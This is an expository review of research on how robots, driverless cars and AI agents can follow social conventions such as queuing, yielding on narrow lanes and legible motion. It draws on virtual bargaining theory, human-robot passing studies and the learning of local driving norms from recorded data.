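Here cL and cH are the costs of waiting for an ordinary and an urgent customer, α is the share of customers who are urgent, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much people value future queues compared with this one. If half of customers are urgent, δ must be at least 0.5 when cH is five times cL, and at least about 0.89 when cH is only one and a half times cL. A weak excuse therefore works only among people who care a great deal about future visits. The minimum δ also rises when urgency is very rare, because few people expect to need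 the favour, or very common, because people are asked for it so often.

White and colleagues tested this idea with cartoons of children queuing for a snack. The strength of the equilibrium helped to predict which exceptions adults would allow, but in the first study a simpler principle explained more of their judgements: a child who waits should get the reward. For example, people were much less willing to let a child skip the line for a snack than for a napkin. In the second study, their judgements also depended on whether the child had already waited and received less than a full snack, such as a bag with half the cookies crushed. The combined models correlated with average judgements at over 0.9, but the researchers tested them on the same answers they had used to fit them. White and colleagues connect these judgements to virtual bargaining, since everyone in the queue might agree to such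 exceptions.

### Why "never cut in" is a poor rule for an agent

One of the bathroom stories involves a cleaner. A cleaning robot that followed a rule never to cut in line would wait behind the people who need the bathroom cleaned. On a map where no line is needed, it would still stand in one. The rule also doesn't cover what the robot should do when it is already in the queue and a diabetic customer asks to go ahead.

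Joining the end is still a sensible default. An agent could make exceptions when nobody loses a place, when the request is quick and isn't for what the others are waiting for, or when its user has already waited and needs a problem fixed. In less clear cases it could ask. White and colleagues cite field experiments in which people were more likely to let someone in who gave an adequate reason. But all these studies are about people cutting in, and customers may be less patient with a robot running an errand for someone who stayed at home.

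Language models can help an agent recognise exceptions to queue rules. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) tested them against 403 people's judgements of line-cutting in a deli, bathroom, airport and classroom. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models predicted judgements of rule-breaking better when prompted to reason in steps than when given standard prompts. It also notes that larger models gave almost all-or-nothing answers to a different set of moral dilemmas, while people were more divided. An agent with the same tendency might confidently cut in line when four in ten people would object.

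### Robots that join a queue

A robot needs to recognise a queue even if it isn't joining one, because an empty gap between people can still be part of the line. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a cleaning robot that drove towards a small gap between the first and second of three people queuing at a café. They moved apart, the robot stopped, and they stared at it, perhaps unsure what it was doing. The second person then made more room.

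Robots have been able to join simple queues for over two decades. In *A Social Robot that Stands in Line* (2002), Yasushi Nakauchi and Reid Simmons used stereo cameras to detect a line of people, modelled the line from the personal space around each person, and had their robot join it. *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018) fits a straight line through everyone the robot detects and picks a point behind the last person. In a test in *Socially-Aware Navigation* (2019), an ordinary path planner sent the robot between the first two of three people queuing at a desk, while the social planner sent it to the end of the queue.

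*Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024) trains a neural network to draw an imaginary U-shaped wall around the queue, open only at the back. The robot can then use an ordinary planner, because the only route to the counter enters the queue behind the last person.

The earlier systems mostly assume that the robot knows where the counter is or which people are queuing. The system in *Where Should I Join?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an instruction such as "join the queue at the coffee stall". It detects the people in view, groups them in many possible ways by distance, and chooses the group that best matches the instruction. A separate network, trained on simulated groups, then predicts where the robot should stand and which way it should face. If someone else joins the line, the robot moves its target only after the change has lasted for three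 camera frames.

The researchers counted a robot's position in a queue as valid if it stood 0.5 to 1.2 metres from the last person and faced within 30 degrees of the queue's direction. A four-legged robot managed this in four of five attempts with a fixed queue, and in four of five when another person joined during its approach. A general navigation model managed it in two of five attempts with the fixed queue and one of five when someone joined. Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the researchers took the permitted distance from general research on personal space, not from the habits of a particular place.

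The size of the gap a robot leaves ahead of it affects whether people realise it is queuing. In two trials, a rival method succeeded only by luck, because it aimed for a spot more than 1.5 metres behind the line and the newcomer happened to end up in front of that spot. If a robot stopped that far back in a real shop, people might step in ahead of it without meaning to cut in.

People in queues leave uneven gaps. Fang and colleagues' system proposes groups by distance, so it could miss the correct group in a test scene where one customer stood at twice the usual spacing. A person in the same situation could ask the customer, "Are you in the queue?"

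## How can strangers agree without speaking?

Two drivers who meet on a single-track lane can't easily talk to each other, but one of them usually starts to reverse within a few seconds.

Explaining how strangers agree without speaking is surprisingly hard. Suppose the drivers on the narrow street are Ann and Ben. Ann should reverse if Ben is going to stay put, and stay put if he is going to reverse. To predict what Ben will do, she has to know what he expects her to do, but she is still deciding that. Ben faces the same circular problem. Chater and colleagues point out that a driverless car does too if it treats other drivers as moving objects whose paths it only has to predict.

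Strangers can fail to settle who goes first even when each is willing to yield. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, 2022) mentions people at a checkout who keep telling each other "You go first!" until both are irritated.

*Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with the Hi-Lo game. Two players choose Hi or Lo without communicating. They get $10 each if both choose Hi, $1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. In experiments, people overwhelmingly choose Hi. Choosing whatever pays most given the other player's choice, known as best response, doesn't explain why, because Lo is the best response to a player who chooses Lo.

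### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine meeting someone in New York on a set date, with no time or place arranged and no way to communicate. The most popular answer was midday at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such answers focal points. They stand out, and each person expects the other to notice this too.

Focal points work less well on the lane. Misyak and colleagues note that they apply best when the parties' interests hardly conflict, and explain less when the options benefit the parties differently. Whoever reverses loses time, so Ann and Ben each want the other to do it. People also need a shared background to see the same thing as obvious. Misyak and colleagues doubt that "let's meet tomorrow in New York" would reliably bring two people together, but it might be enough for coworkers who have often met for lunch at their company's New York office.

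### What would the drivers agree?

Two people can break the loop through virtual bargaining, which means acting on the agreement they would reach if they could talk. This works if both know what that agreement would be. In the Hi-Lo game, the players would immediately agree on Hi, so each can choose it without talking.

Now suppose Ann can reverse to a passing place in 3 seconds, while Ben would need 20. The losses below are invented and in seconds, with Ann's first. Each driver loses 30 seconds in a standoff. If both reverse, each loses another 5 seconds while they sort out who goes.

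| | Ben stays | Ben reverses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays** | 30, 30 | 0, 20 |
| **Ann reverses** | 3, 0 | 8, 25 |

There are two equilibria, and in each a different driver reverses while the other stays. Ann would prefer Ben to reverse, but both can see that any discussion would end with her reversing.

Misyak and colleagues turn this intuition into a calculation with two steps. The first step is to find the feasible agreements. An agreement is feasible if neither party's most profitable way of breaking it would harm the other, and this includes every equilibrium. The second step is to choose the feasible agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains, compared with what they would get if they failed to agree. This is the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining. Taking the standoff as the failure to agree, the products are:

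Ann reverses: (30 − 3) × (30 − 0) = 810

Ben reverses: (30 − 0) × (30 − 20) = 300

So Ann reverses. Strictly, the theory's fallback must be one of the game's equilibria, and the standoff isn't one. If we use the mixed equilibrium instead, Ann loses about 6.9 seconds on average and Ben about 21.4. The products are then roughly 83 and 10, and Ann still reverses.

Adding up the lost seconds would also give the right answer here, but not always. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, compare an agreement that gives the players 10 and 1 with one that gives them 5 each. The first has the higher total, but the player who gets 1 would never accept it. If both players get nothing when they fail to agree, the products are 10 and 25, which favors the equal split.

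Virtual bargains also reflect power, as real ones do. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes two people choosing seats at a restaurant table where only one chair has a good sea view. Friends would probably both take the side seats, but a chief executive dining with a new employee would probably get the view. An agent that copied all the bargains people reach would therefore copy some unfair ones.

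The facts behind the bargain must be common knowledge, meaning that both drivers know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. Suppose Ann's passing place is behind a bend, where Ben can't see it. He may think she is as stuck as he is. Even if he knows about it, she may not realise that he does, and may wonder why he is waiting. Ann can solve this by starting to reverse, which shows Ben that she has somewhere to go.

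An AI agent could carry out this reasoning explicitly. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to list everyone involved and the possible ways of handling the situation, and to simulate a negotiation. But the answer is useful on the lane only if the other driver reaches it too. In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) writes that getting several agents with conflicting interests to converge on the same bargain is a difficult unsolved problem.

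### Where bargaining and best response disagree

The lane example can't show whether people bargain in their heads, because the best bargain there is also an equilibrium, which other theories could predict too. Misyak and Chater therefore designed a game in which the best bargain is not an equilibrium.

The Boobytrap game adds a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the original game, two players get 30 points each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 40. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. The third move is to cooperate and set a trap. A player who sets the trap loses 1 point, and a player who defects against it gets −100.

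Standard game theory still predicts that both players defect. Cooperating without a trap is always 1 point better than cooperating with one, so nobody should pay for a trap, and without traps the game is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the players could talk, they might agree that both set traps and get 29 each. A player who then left off the trap would gain a point without hurting the other, so the agreement is feasible. In fact, they don't need to set traps every time. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates without a trap, defecting is no better than cooperating when

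40p − 100(1 − p) ≤ 30

This gives p ≤ 13/14, so a trap about 7% of the time is enough.

Eighteen students at the University of Warwick played for money, with a new anonymous partner each time. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, they defected 92.5% of the time. In the full Boobytrap game, they defected 8.9% of the time, cooperated without a trap 69.4% of the time and set a trap 21.7% of the time. None of the 90 games ended with both players defecting.

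Standard game theory clearly fails here, but the result doesn't establish that the students were bargaining in their heads. They set traps about three times as often as the best bargain requires, and may have done so out of spite or by mistake. Misyak and Chater propose two experiments to check. In one, a coin toss decides the partner's moves. People can't bargain with a coin, so they should set far fewer traps if they had been bargaining, whereas spiteful players would keep setting them. In the other, a defector who hits a trap still gets 25 points. Such a weak trap deters defection only if players set it at least two-thirds of the time, and setting traps that often would be hard to explain as a mistake.

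*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* raises the more basic objection that it is unclear why a bargain that never took place should give anyone a reason to act, or to expect others to do their part. On the lane, the first half of this objection has little force, because once Ann expects Ben to stay put, reversing is in her own interest. The second half is harder to answer, because her expectation may come partly from having often seen the driver nearer a passing place reverse, and not only from the imaginary bargain.

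### Tacit commitments

Two drivers who meet on a lane usually need several moves to get past each other. Ann reverses first and relies on Ben to drive through promptly, although he has promised nothing. *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments* (Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater, 2021) extends virtual bargaining to cases like this.

Melkonyan and colleagues use the example of two farmers who help with each other's harvest on alternate days. A selfish farmer would skip the last day, since no more help is coming. The other farmer, expecting this, would skip the day before, and by the same reasoning neither would ever start. They avoid this conclusion by assuming that each party judges an agreement by the worse of two outcomes: both keep it, or the other party breaks it in whatever way benefits that other party most. Alternating days does well by this measure because a cheat takes only one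 day's work. Bringing in one farmer's whole harvest first does badly because that farmer could then walk away.

The same reasoning can make threats believable. Suppose a petrol station attendant on an isolated road sells fuel for 6 that costs 4 to supply and is worth 8 to the motorist, so each gains 2. If the motorist drives off without paying, the attendant can start a fight that leaves each of them 10 worse off. By then, fighting would only add to the attendant's loss, so standard theory predicts that the attendant wouldn't fight, the motorist wouldn't pay, and the attendant therefore wouldn't provide the fuel. In a virtual bargain, the attendant is committed to fighting if the motorist doesn't pay. A motorist who refuses to pay gets, on average, 8 minus 10 times the probability of a fight, so paying is at least as good once that probability reaches 60%.

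This works only if the attendant doesn't reconsider. Melkonyan and colleagues show that their model gives the same bleak prediction as the standard one if the parties can renegotiate at every step.

That is a problem for robots and driverless cars, whose planners often recalculate many times a second. A car that has stopped to let someone through might set off again as soon as a gap appears, because its planner calculates only what is best from that moment on. Its designers could prevent this by making the planner track what the car has tacitly agreed to. They presumably wouldn't want the car to enforce those agreements by threatening actions that would harm both sides.

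### When two bargains look equally obvious

If Ann and Ben each needed 10 seconds to reverse, both products would be 600, so neither option would score higher. Melkonyan and colleagues accept that people can't reliably form a tacit agreement when the outcome of the imagined bargaining is unclear.

A precedent can break the tie. In an example from Misyak and colleagues, two people who must choose the same digit have already succeeded once with 6, so they are likely to choose 6 again. But both must know about the precedent, so it doesn't help Ben if Ann settled the matter with another driver yesterday. Strangers therefore depend on precedents that the whole community shares, such as a local convention.

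If Ann comes from a town where the uphill car goes first and Ben from one where the downhill car does, each may think a different bargain is obvious and then suspect the other of bad faith. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* suggests that people who overestimate what they have in common tend to blame the other side when an interaction fails. It describes someone who tidies a neighbour's garden every week and receives a bottle of wine each time. If the neighbour goes away for two weeks, the gardener may expect two bottles when the neighbour returns, but the neighbour sees the wine as a token of thanks and brings one.

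The formal theory can't settle the dispute between Ann and Ben, because it uses only the payoffs, which can be the same under both rules. Misyak and colleagues say that people may need a further virtual bargain about which precedent applies, and that this could take a lot of reasoning. When the answer isn't obvious, people often bargain for real, with a glance, a nod or a few words. An agent could do the same by treating a near-tie in its calculation as a reason to slow down and signal.

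### Movement as communication

People also have to interpret signals. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that people convey far more than their words literally mean because listeners work out what the speaker must have intended, and the same reasoning applies to gestures. Chater describes someone at a crowded conference who sees a colleague arrive, points to her own name badge and then points across the room. The colleague understands that the registration desk is over there. In an empty room, where the desk would be in plain view, the same gesture might seem like an order to go and register.

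The meaning of a car's indicator also depends on the surroundings. In an example from Chater and colleagues, Ann needs to pull out round an obstruction, and an oncoming car signals a left turn. If the turning is opposite the obstruction, the other car is about to use the stretch of road that Ann needs, so she should wait. If the car will turn into a driveway before it reaches the obstruction, the same signal means that the road will be free.

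People can give the same signal opposite meanings within one game. *Representational change is integral to reasoning* describes a game by Misyak and colleagues with three boxes, some containing bananas and the others scorpions. One player knows what is in each box and can mark only one. A second player knows only how many boxes of each kind there are. If one box has bananas, a mark on it can mean "open this". If two have bananas, it is better to mark the box with scorpions, so that the mark means "avoid this" and the second player can open the other two.

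Some movements are informative even if nobody recognises them as a message. Misyak and Chater contrast a goalkeeper who looks at a defender before passing with one who points. Goalkeepers usually kick where they are looking, so an observer can guess from the look where the ball will go, but the pointing helps only if the observer realises that it is a signal. Similarly, a driver who slows down gives a pedestrian more time whatever the driver meant, while flashing the headlights helps only if the pedestrian recognises it as a signal.

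### Legible and predictable motion

The roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguish legible motion from predictable motion. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer what the robot intends. It is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect from a robot whose intention they already know. In terms of probabilities:

Legible motion maximises P(intention | movement)

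Predictable motion maximises P(movement | intention)

Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles. The predictable movement is to reach straight for it, but at first this looks much like reaching for the other bottle. If the robot starts this way 60% of the time when it is reaching for the right bottle and 50% of the time when it is reaching for the left, an observer who initially thought both equally likely is only 55% sure it is reaching for the right one. A wide swing to the right is much rarer, but if it happens 5% of the time for the right bottle and 0.1% for the left, the observer is 98% sure. Dragan and colleagues tested legibility by showing people the first part of recorded reaching movements and asking them to guess the goal and rate their confidence.

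Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor knows that it is heading for the other end, but needs to know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compares ways for a robot to show this, in a study of 45 people at the University of Michigan. Participants walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot came the other way at 0.33 metres per second.

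Each participant met five versions of the robot. The first made its destination clear, and the second moved towards a side chosen at random. The third chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take. The fourth, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side the two were already starting to take. The fifth only avoided collisions. For each encounter, the researchers noted when the predicted gap between robot and person rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there, and measured how long this happened before the two were closest.

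| What the robot did | Time before closest point | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Random side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Collision avoidance only | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Clear destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

People also walked more smoothly with the three robots that signalled a side. The random-side robot used the usual passing side only about half the time, yet it settled encounters much earlier than the last two robots in the table. An early signal therefore seems to help even when it goes against the local convention, at least with a slow robot in a laboratory. But participants rated both robots that responded to their movements as more competent than the random-side one.

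It is less certain that people understood these robots better. Goyal and colleagues treat an early resolution as a sign that the person recognised the robot's intention early, but a robot that moves aside widens the gap even if the person never looks at it. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between the five robots. The question may have been poorly suited to a corridor, where the destination is obvious.

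### Does legible motion help distracted people?

Goyal and colleagues model an observer's belief with a formula that includes inattention, λ:

P(right) = e^(−R/λ) / (e^(−R/λ) + e^(−L/λ))

Here R and L measure how badly the robot's movement fits an intention to pass on the right or left. If R is 1 and L is 3, an attentive observer with λ = 1 is 88% sure that the robot will pass on the right. A distracted observer with λ = 10 is only 55% sure, so they should learn much less from the same movement.

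In a second study, another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met three of the robots. The encounter was settled 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive robot and 0.81 seconds with the one that only avoided collisions. People again walked more smoothly with Social Momentum than with the collision-avoiding robot, but their ratings of the three didn't differ significantly.

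The researchers expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did, and both groups seem to have benefited about equally. One possible reason, which Goyal and colleagues suggest, is that people notice movement out of the corner of their eye. Another is that the robot got out of the way. The distraction may also have been mild, since 91% of participants answered all the questions correctly.

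### A robot that turns its body

In a very narrow space, people show that they are yielding by turning their bodies as well as by changing their paths. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020) asked colleagues at a Japanese laboratory to play a shop clerk and a customer passing in a narrow aisle. In 54 passes, 99 of the 108 people stepped aside, kept moving forward and turned their bodies as they passed. The clerk, who was supposed to give the customer priority, usually turned first.

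The researchers then had 23 people shop in a mock store with aisles 95 centimetres wide, where they repeatedly met a robot clerk. The robot always stepped aside. In different sessions, it either kept moving or stopped, and either turned 60 degrees towards the customer or faced straight ahead. When it turned, it began about 1.8 seconds before the two passed each other, to give the customer time to notice.

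Participants rated the robot as warmer and more likeable when it turned. They also found it slightly warmer when it kept moving, but no more likeable. The robot was almost round, so turning freed hardly any space, and its effect must have come mainly from how people interpreted it. Some felt welcomed, while others felt the robot was watching them. All the participants were Japanese, and the ratings don't show whether turning helped anyone pass more easily.

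Some participants chose the same side as the robot and tried to make it switch. The robot had committed to its side and stopped in front of them until they moved. In the earlier observations, when two people ended up on the same side, one of them waited or stepped across.

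## Can agents learn conventions from local data?

When two ways of settling who goes first seem equally obvious, people follow local convention, so an agent new to a place has to learn what people there do. Recordings of local traffic are the natural starting point. The agent can copy the behavior they show, or use them to infer what the drivers wanted and which rules they followed.

### Copying recorded drivers

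Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce people's recorded actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a neural network receives a recorded situation and predicts what the driver did next, such as braking gently or turning the wheel two degrees. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recordings as closely as possible.

Imitating recorded drivers works while the agent stays in situations like the recorded ones, but its own small mistakes take it out of them. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) explains that each steering error changes where the car is next. The car drifts into positions that are rare or missing in the data, where its steering may get worse. On a narrow street, a car that stops half a metre further out than any recorded driver may block the oncoming car, and the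 recordings won't show how to recover.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, errors under behavioural cloning grow with the square of the number of decisions. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions. If it always recovers at once, it can expect 0.1 wrong decisions in a drive of 100 decisions and 0.2 in a drive of 200. If it never recovers, because everything after the first mistake is unfamiliar, it can expect about 4.9 in the shorter drive and 18.8 in the longer one, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors.

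DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a well-known remedy. The agent drives, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it encountered, and the agent trains again with those answers added. Errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the drive. Letting a half-trained car make mistakes on a real road is dangerous, so the steering study collects this extra data only with controllers that it has certified as stable. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) needs no expert. It lets a model that predicts vehicles' paths drift off course, then trains it towards the path that the recorded vehicle took.

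Training an agent to follow the recorded path probably suits lane-keeping better than negotiation. A recorded driver may have waited because the other car arrived first. If the agent arrives earlier than that driver did, waiting may be wrong, and the recording can't show how the other driver would have reacted.

The other weakness of imitation is that a record of yielding doesn't show why someone yielded. Suppose the car going uphill arrived first in 95 of 100 recorded meetings, and went first in all 95. One network could learn to favour uphill cars and another to favour whichever car arrived first, and both would predict at least 95 of the meetings correctly. Their predictions would differ for the other five, and for most meetings on any street where the uphill car tends to arrive second.

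Recorded drivers also make mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that even a perfect copy of an expert's recorded behaviour can perform badly if that behaviour doesn't fully reflect what the expert meant to do. A copy also reproduces any unsafe or unfair habits in the recordings.

### Inferring what drivers care about

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reasons behind behaviour, by inferring the goals and weights that would explain it. A common version assumes that

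P(path) ∝ exp(w·f)

Here f lists the features of a path, such as how much delay it causes, and w lists their weights. The path's score, w·f, is the sum of each feature times its weight. Under this rule, drivers usually take high-scoring paths but sometimes take others. The method looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable.

For example, suppose a driver can wait 4 seconds for another car to turn, or go first and make the other car wait 10 seconds. Let each second of the driver's own delay have a weight of −0.5, and each second of the other driver's delay a weight of −0.3. Waiting then scores −2 and going scores −3, so

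P(wait) = e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−3)) ≈ 73%

An observer who knows only that 73% of drivers wait can't work out the two weights. Weights of −1 and −0.5 would fit equally well, and so would 0 and −0.1, which would mean that drivers don't mind their own delay. To tell these pairs apart, the observer needs encounters with different delays. If waiting took 8 seconds instead of 4, the original weights would predict that 27% of drivers wait, compared with 5% for −1 and −0.5, and 73% for 0 and −0.1.

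Weights are more useful than copied actions in an unfamiliar situation, because the agent can use them to score paths that nobody has recorded. But the method can only learn weights for the features on its list. Drivers in the two towns with opposite rules may feel the same about delays and crashes, so if those are the only features, the method will find the same weights in both. Somebody has to think to add a feature such as "an uphill car had to wait for a downhill one".

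### How much do drivers care about each other?

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own, written as an angle θ:

utility = cos(θ) × own reward + sin(θ) × other's reward

At θ = 0° a driver cares only about their own outcome, at 45° about both equally, and at 90° only about the other person's. A driver with a negative θ is competitive and prefers the other to do worse. A driver who would lose 4 seconds by waiting and save the other driver 10 will wait if θ is above about 22°. If waiting would save the other driver only 2 seconds, θ has to be above about 63°.

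This measure comes from psychology. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) used it to predict how drivers would behave in 92 merges from a slip road into congested traffic on US Highway 101. They learned the reward weights from recordings by inverse reinforcement learning. For each driver, they compared the paths predicted by different angles with the driver's actual movements and used the angle that fitted best.

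They compared the errors with those of a simple model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes. With that model's error scaled to 1, the error was 0.947 for a model of selfish drivers who respond to one another, 0.821 when each driver had the best fixed angle, and 0.753 when the angle could change during the merge. Most of the 25% improvement therefore came from the angles, though a model whose angle can change also has more freedom to fit each driver.

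It is less clear that the angle measures a driver's character. In one merge, a driver in the main lane looked selfish after 2 seconds, more considerate after 5, when they dropped back to leave a gap, and selfish again once the other car had merged. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane. But any driver whose lane is ending has a reason to push in, whatever their character. One city's drivers might therefore have a lower average angle than another's only because its recordings contain more merges.

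*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises a more technical objection. The formula needs a separate reward for each driver, but some benefits, such as avoiding a crash, are hard to divide because both drivers share them.

### Copied driving in a new city

Driving behaviour copied from people in one city can transfer poorly to another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model by behavioural cloning on recordings from Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where it controlled every moving vehicle. The model reached its goal in 42% of cases, compared with 88% when the recorded human drivers' actions were replayed through the same simulator.

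Few of the failures look like misunderstandings between drivers. The car left the road in 36.0% of all cases and hit another vehicle in 3.9%, with some cases counted in both figures. In another 20.5%, it ran out of time. When the researchers moved a model trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, to Boston, it stayed on the left in one example and caused a head-on collision.

A model trained on 3,200 nine-second recordings of Singapore traffic reached its goal there in only 55% of cases. The recordings total eight hours, and Wang and colleagues note that imitation usually needs far more. They got much better results by letting the Boston model practise on a map of Singapore while keeping it close to its original human-like driving. But they say that local driving culture and social conventions are still hard to capture from a map.

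### A German driving model in China and the United States

If local recordings are scarce, an agent could learn most of its driving elsewhere and use them only for what is different. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hongliang Lu, Shuqi Shen and colleagues, divides driving into an "archetype" that all drivers share and a "culture" that varies between places. The value of an action *a* in a situation *s* is

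Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a)·w

The archetype, Ψ, is a neural network that produces 12 numbers for each situation and action. The network's inputs are the car's speed and acceleration and its time to collision with vehicles in eight directions. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to crash if neither changed speed. The culture, w, is a list of 12 weights.

Lu and colleagues first trained the archetype on German motorway recordings, with all 12 weights set to one. They then froze the archetype and refitted only the weights, using 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data. Having only 12 numbers to refit helps explain why so little data could be enough. Despite the method's name, its training target is the recorded acceleration, so it resembles imitation with a small adjustable part.

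They compared the refitted model with the unchanged German one and with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which they trained from scratch on local data. The table shows the errors in time to collision on 100 randomly chosen cases.

| Model | Local data used | Error in China | Error in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| German model, refitted | 1.33% (China), 2.2% (US) | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| German model, unchanged | None | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
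| LSTM | 80% | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| LSTM | 30% | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

The refitted model also changed lanes about as often as local drivers, in about 32% of Chinese trajectories and 29% of American ones. An LSTM trained on 5% of the local data changed lanes far too often, in 53% of Chinese trajectories and 56% of American ones.

In the United States, refitting reduced the error in speed from 2.3 to 0.09 metres per second but slightly increased the error in acceleration, from 0.40 to 0.46 metres per second squared. Some of the printed figures look wrong. In a comparison of how speeds and accelerations are distributed, the speed and acceleration errors are identical within each country, although they have different units.

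The main claim is that the method reduces the need for local data by up to 98.67%. The comparison with the LSTM doesn't show that this reduction comes from separating archetype from culture, because the refitted model had already learned from all the German data, while the LSTM started untrained. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary network trained on the German data and then adjusted with the same 1.33% of the Chinese data. If that network did equally well, the benefit would come from the earlier training on the German data.

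### Is it culture or congestion?

It is also doubtful that the 12 weights represent culture, because the recordings cover different ranges of speed. Most speeds in the German recordings are between 54 and 162 km/h, while most in the Chinese and American recordings are below 90 km/h. Lu and colleagues sorted the drivers in each country into three equal groups, from conservative to aggressive. The conservative group averaged 8 km/h in China and 11 km/h in the United States, and even the aggressive groups averaged only 54 and 46 km/h.

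These speeds are typical of traffic jams. The paper that Lu and colleagues cite for the Chinese recordings applies them to systems that drive in congestion, and the American recordings come from the collection that Schwarting's team used to study merges into congested traffic. A German driver in a jam would also drive at 8 km/h, so the refitted weights may mostly describe heavy traffic. Similarly, the type of crossing in Munich changed drivers' behaviour more than the choice of city did.

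Researchers could check this by refitting the weights on German traffic jams and seeing whether the result resembles the Chinese weights. They could also compare only moments when speeds and distances between cars were similar in both countries. If the weights still differed, culture would be a more convincing explanation, although road design and traffic law could also play a part.

Even then, the study wouldn't show that an agent had learned whom to let through. All the recordings come from highways, and none of the measures covers yielding. Lane changes come closest, but counting them doesn't show whether the driver behind made room. An agent could match a city's average speed, acceleration and number of lane changes and still go at the wrong moment on a narrow street.

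A percentage of a dataset can also be misleading. If it refers to distance driven, 1.33% of the Chinese data is about 87 km and 2.2% of the American data is about 111 km. That is plenty for learning how closely drivers follow each other, which they do all the time, but it might include very few disputes over priority.

In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pedestrian by trial and error, then trained it further in a setting where drivers yielded much more. The pedestrian then ran and stepped back less often and walked across more smoothly. But the new setting also had fewer and slower cars, which could also have caused these changes. Because the researchers constructed the setting themselves, the experiment shows that the pedestrian can adapt, but not that it behaves like people in a real city.

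*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) proposes, but does not test, fine-tuning cars for each country with a separate reward model that reflects the country's laws and culture. The reward model would need the same checks, since it could also treat behavior caused by a busy road as a national habit.

### Separating the task from the partner's habits

Lu and colleagues learned their archetype from German data alone, and nothing in the training kept German habits out of it. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, train an agent with several partners instead. When every partner does the same thing in a situation, the task probably requires it, whereas differences between partners probably come from their conventions.

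In one of their games, two players each choose one of four options without talking, and both score a point if they choose the same good one. When there is only one good option, the task determines the answer. When there are two, the players need a convention. The agent has one network for the task and another for each partner, and multiplies their outputs:

P(action) ∝ task network × partner network

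Suppose there are two good options. The task network gives each a probability of 50%, and the partner network gives them 90% and 10% because this partner usually picks the first. The agent then picks the first 90% of the time. To keep the two networks' roles separate, training pushes the task network towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. When the agent meets a new partner, it keeps the task network and starts a new partner network.

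Shih and colleagues also tested whether people carry conventions from one task to another. Twenty-three pairs practised the game and then played a new version together. On their first try, they coordinated much better when they had already had to choose between the same two good options than when that combination was new.

The agents generally adapted better to new partners than agents trained with three other methods, both in this game and in a block-placing task and a small version of the card game Hanabi. The partners in these tests were computer programs, though some copied choices from the human study. The agent also always knew which partner it had. The other driver on a narrow street is usually a stranger, so a self-driving car would need a network for each locale rather than one for each partner. It would also need recordings from several places to learn what varies between them.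 It might then learn that drivers avoid crashes everywhere but let the uphill car go first only in some towns.

### Inferring a shared norm

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, an agent assumes that the people around it share a set of norms and tries to work out which. It starts with a list of possible norms and a probability for each. Whenever it sees somebody act, it updates every probability by Bayes' rule:

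P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

An action that costs someone something is especially informative, because a norm may explain what self-interest doesn't.

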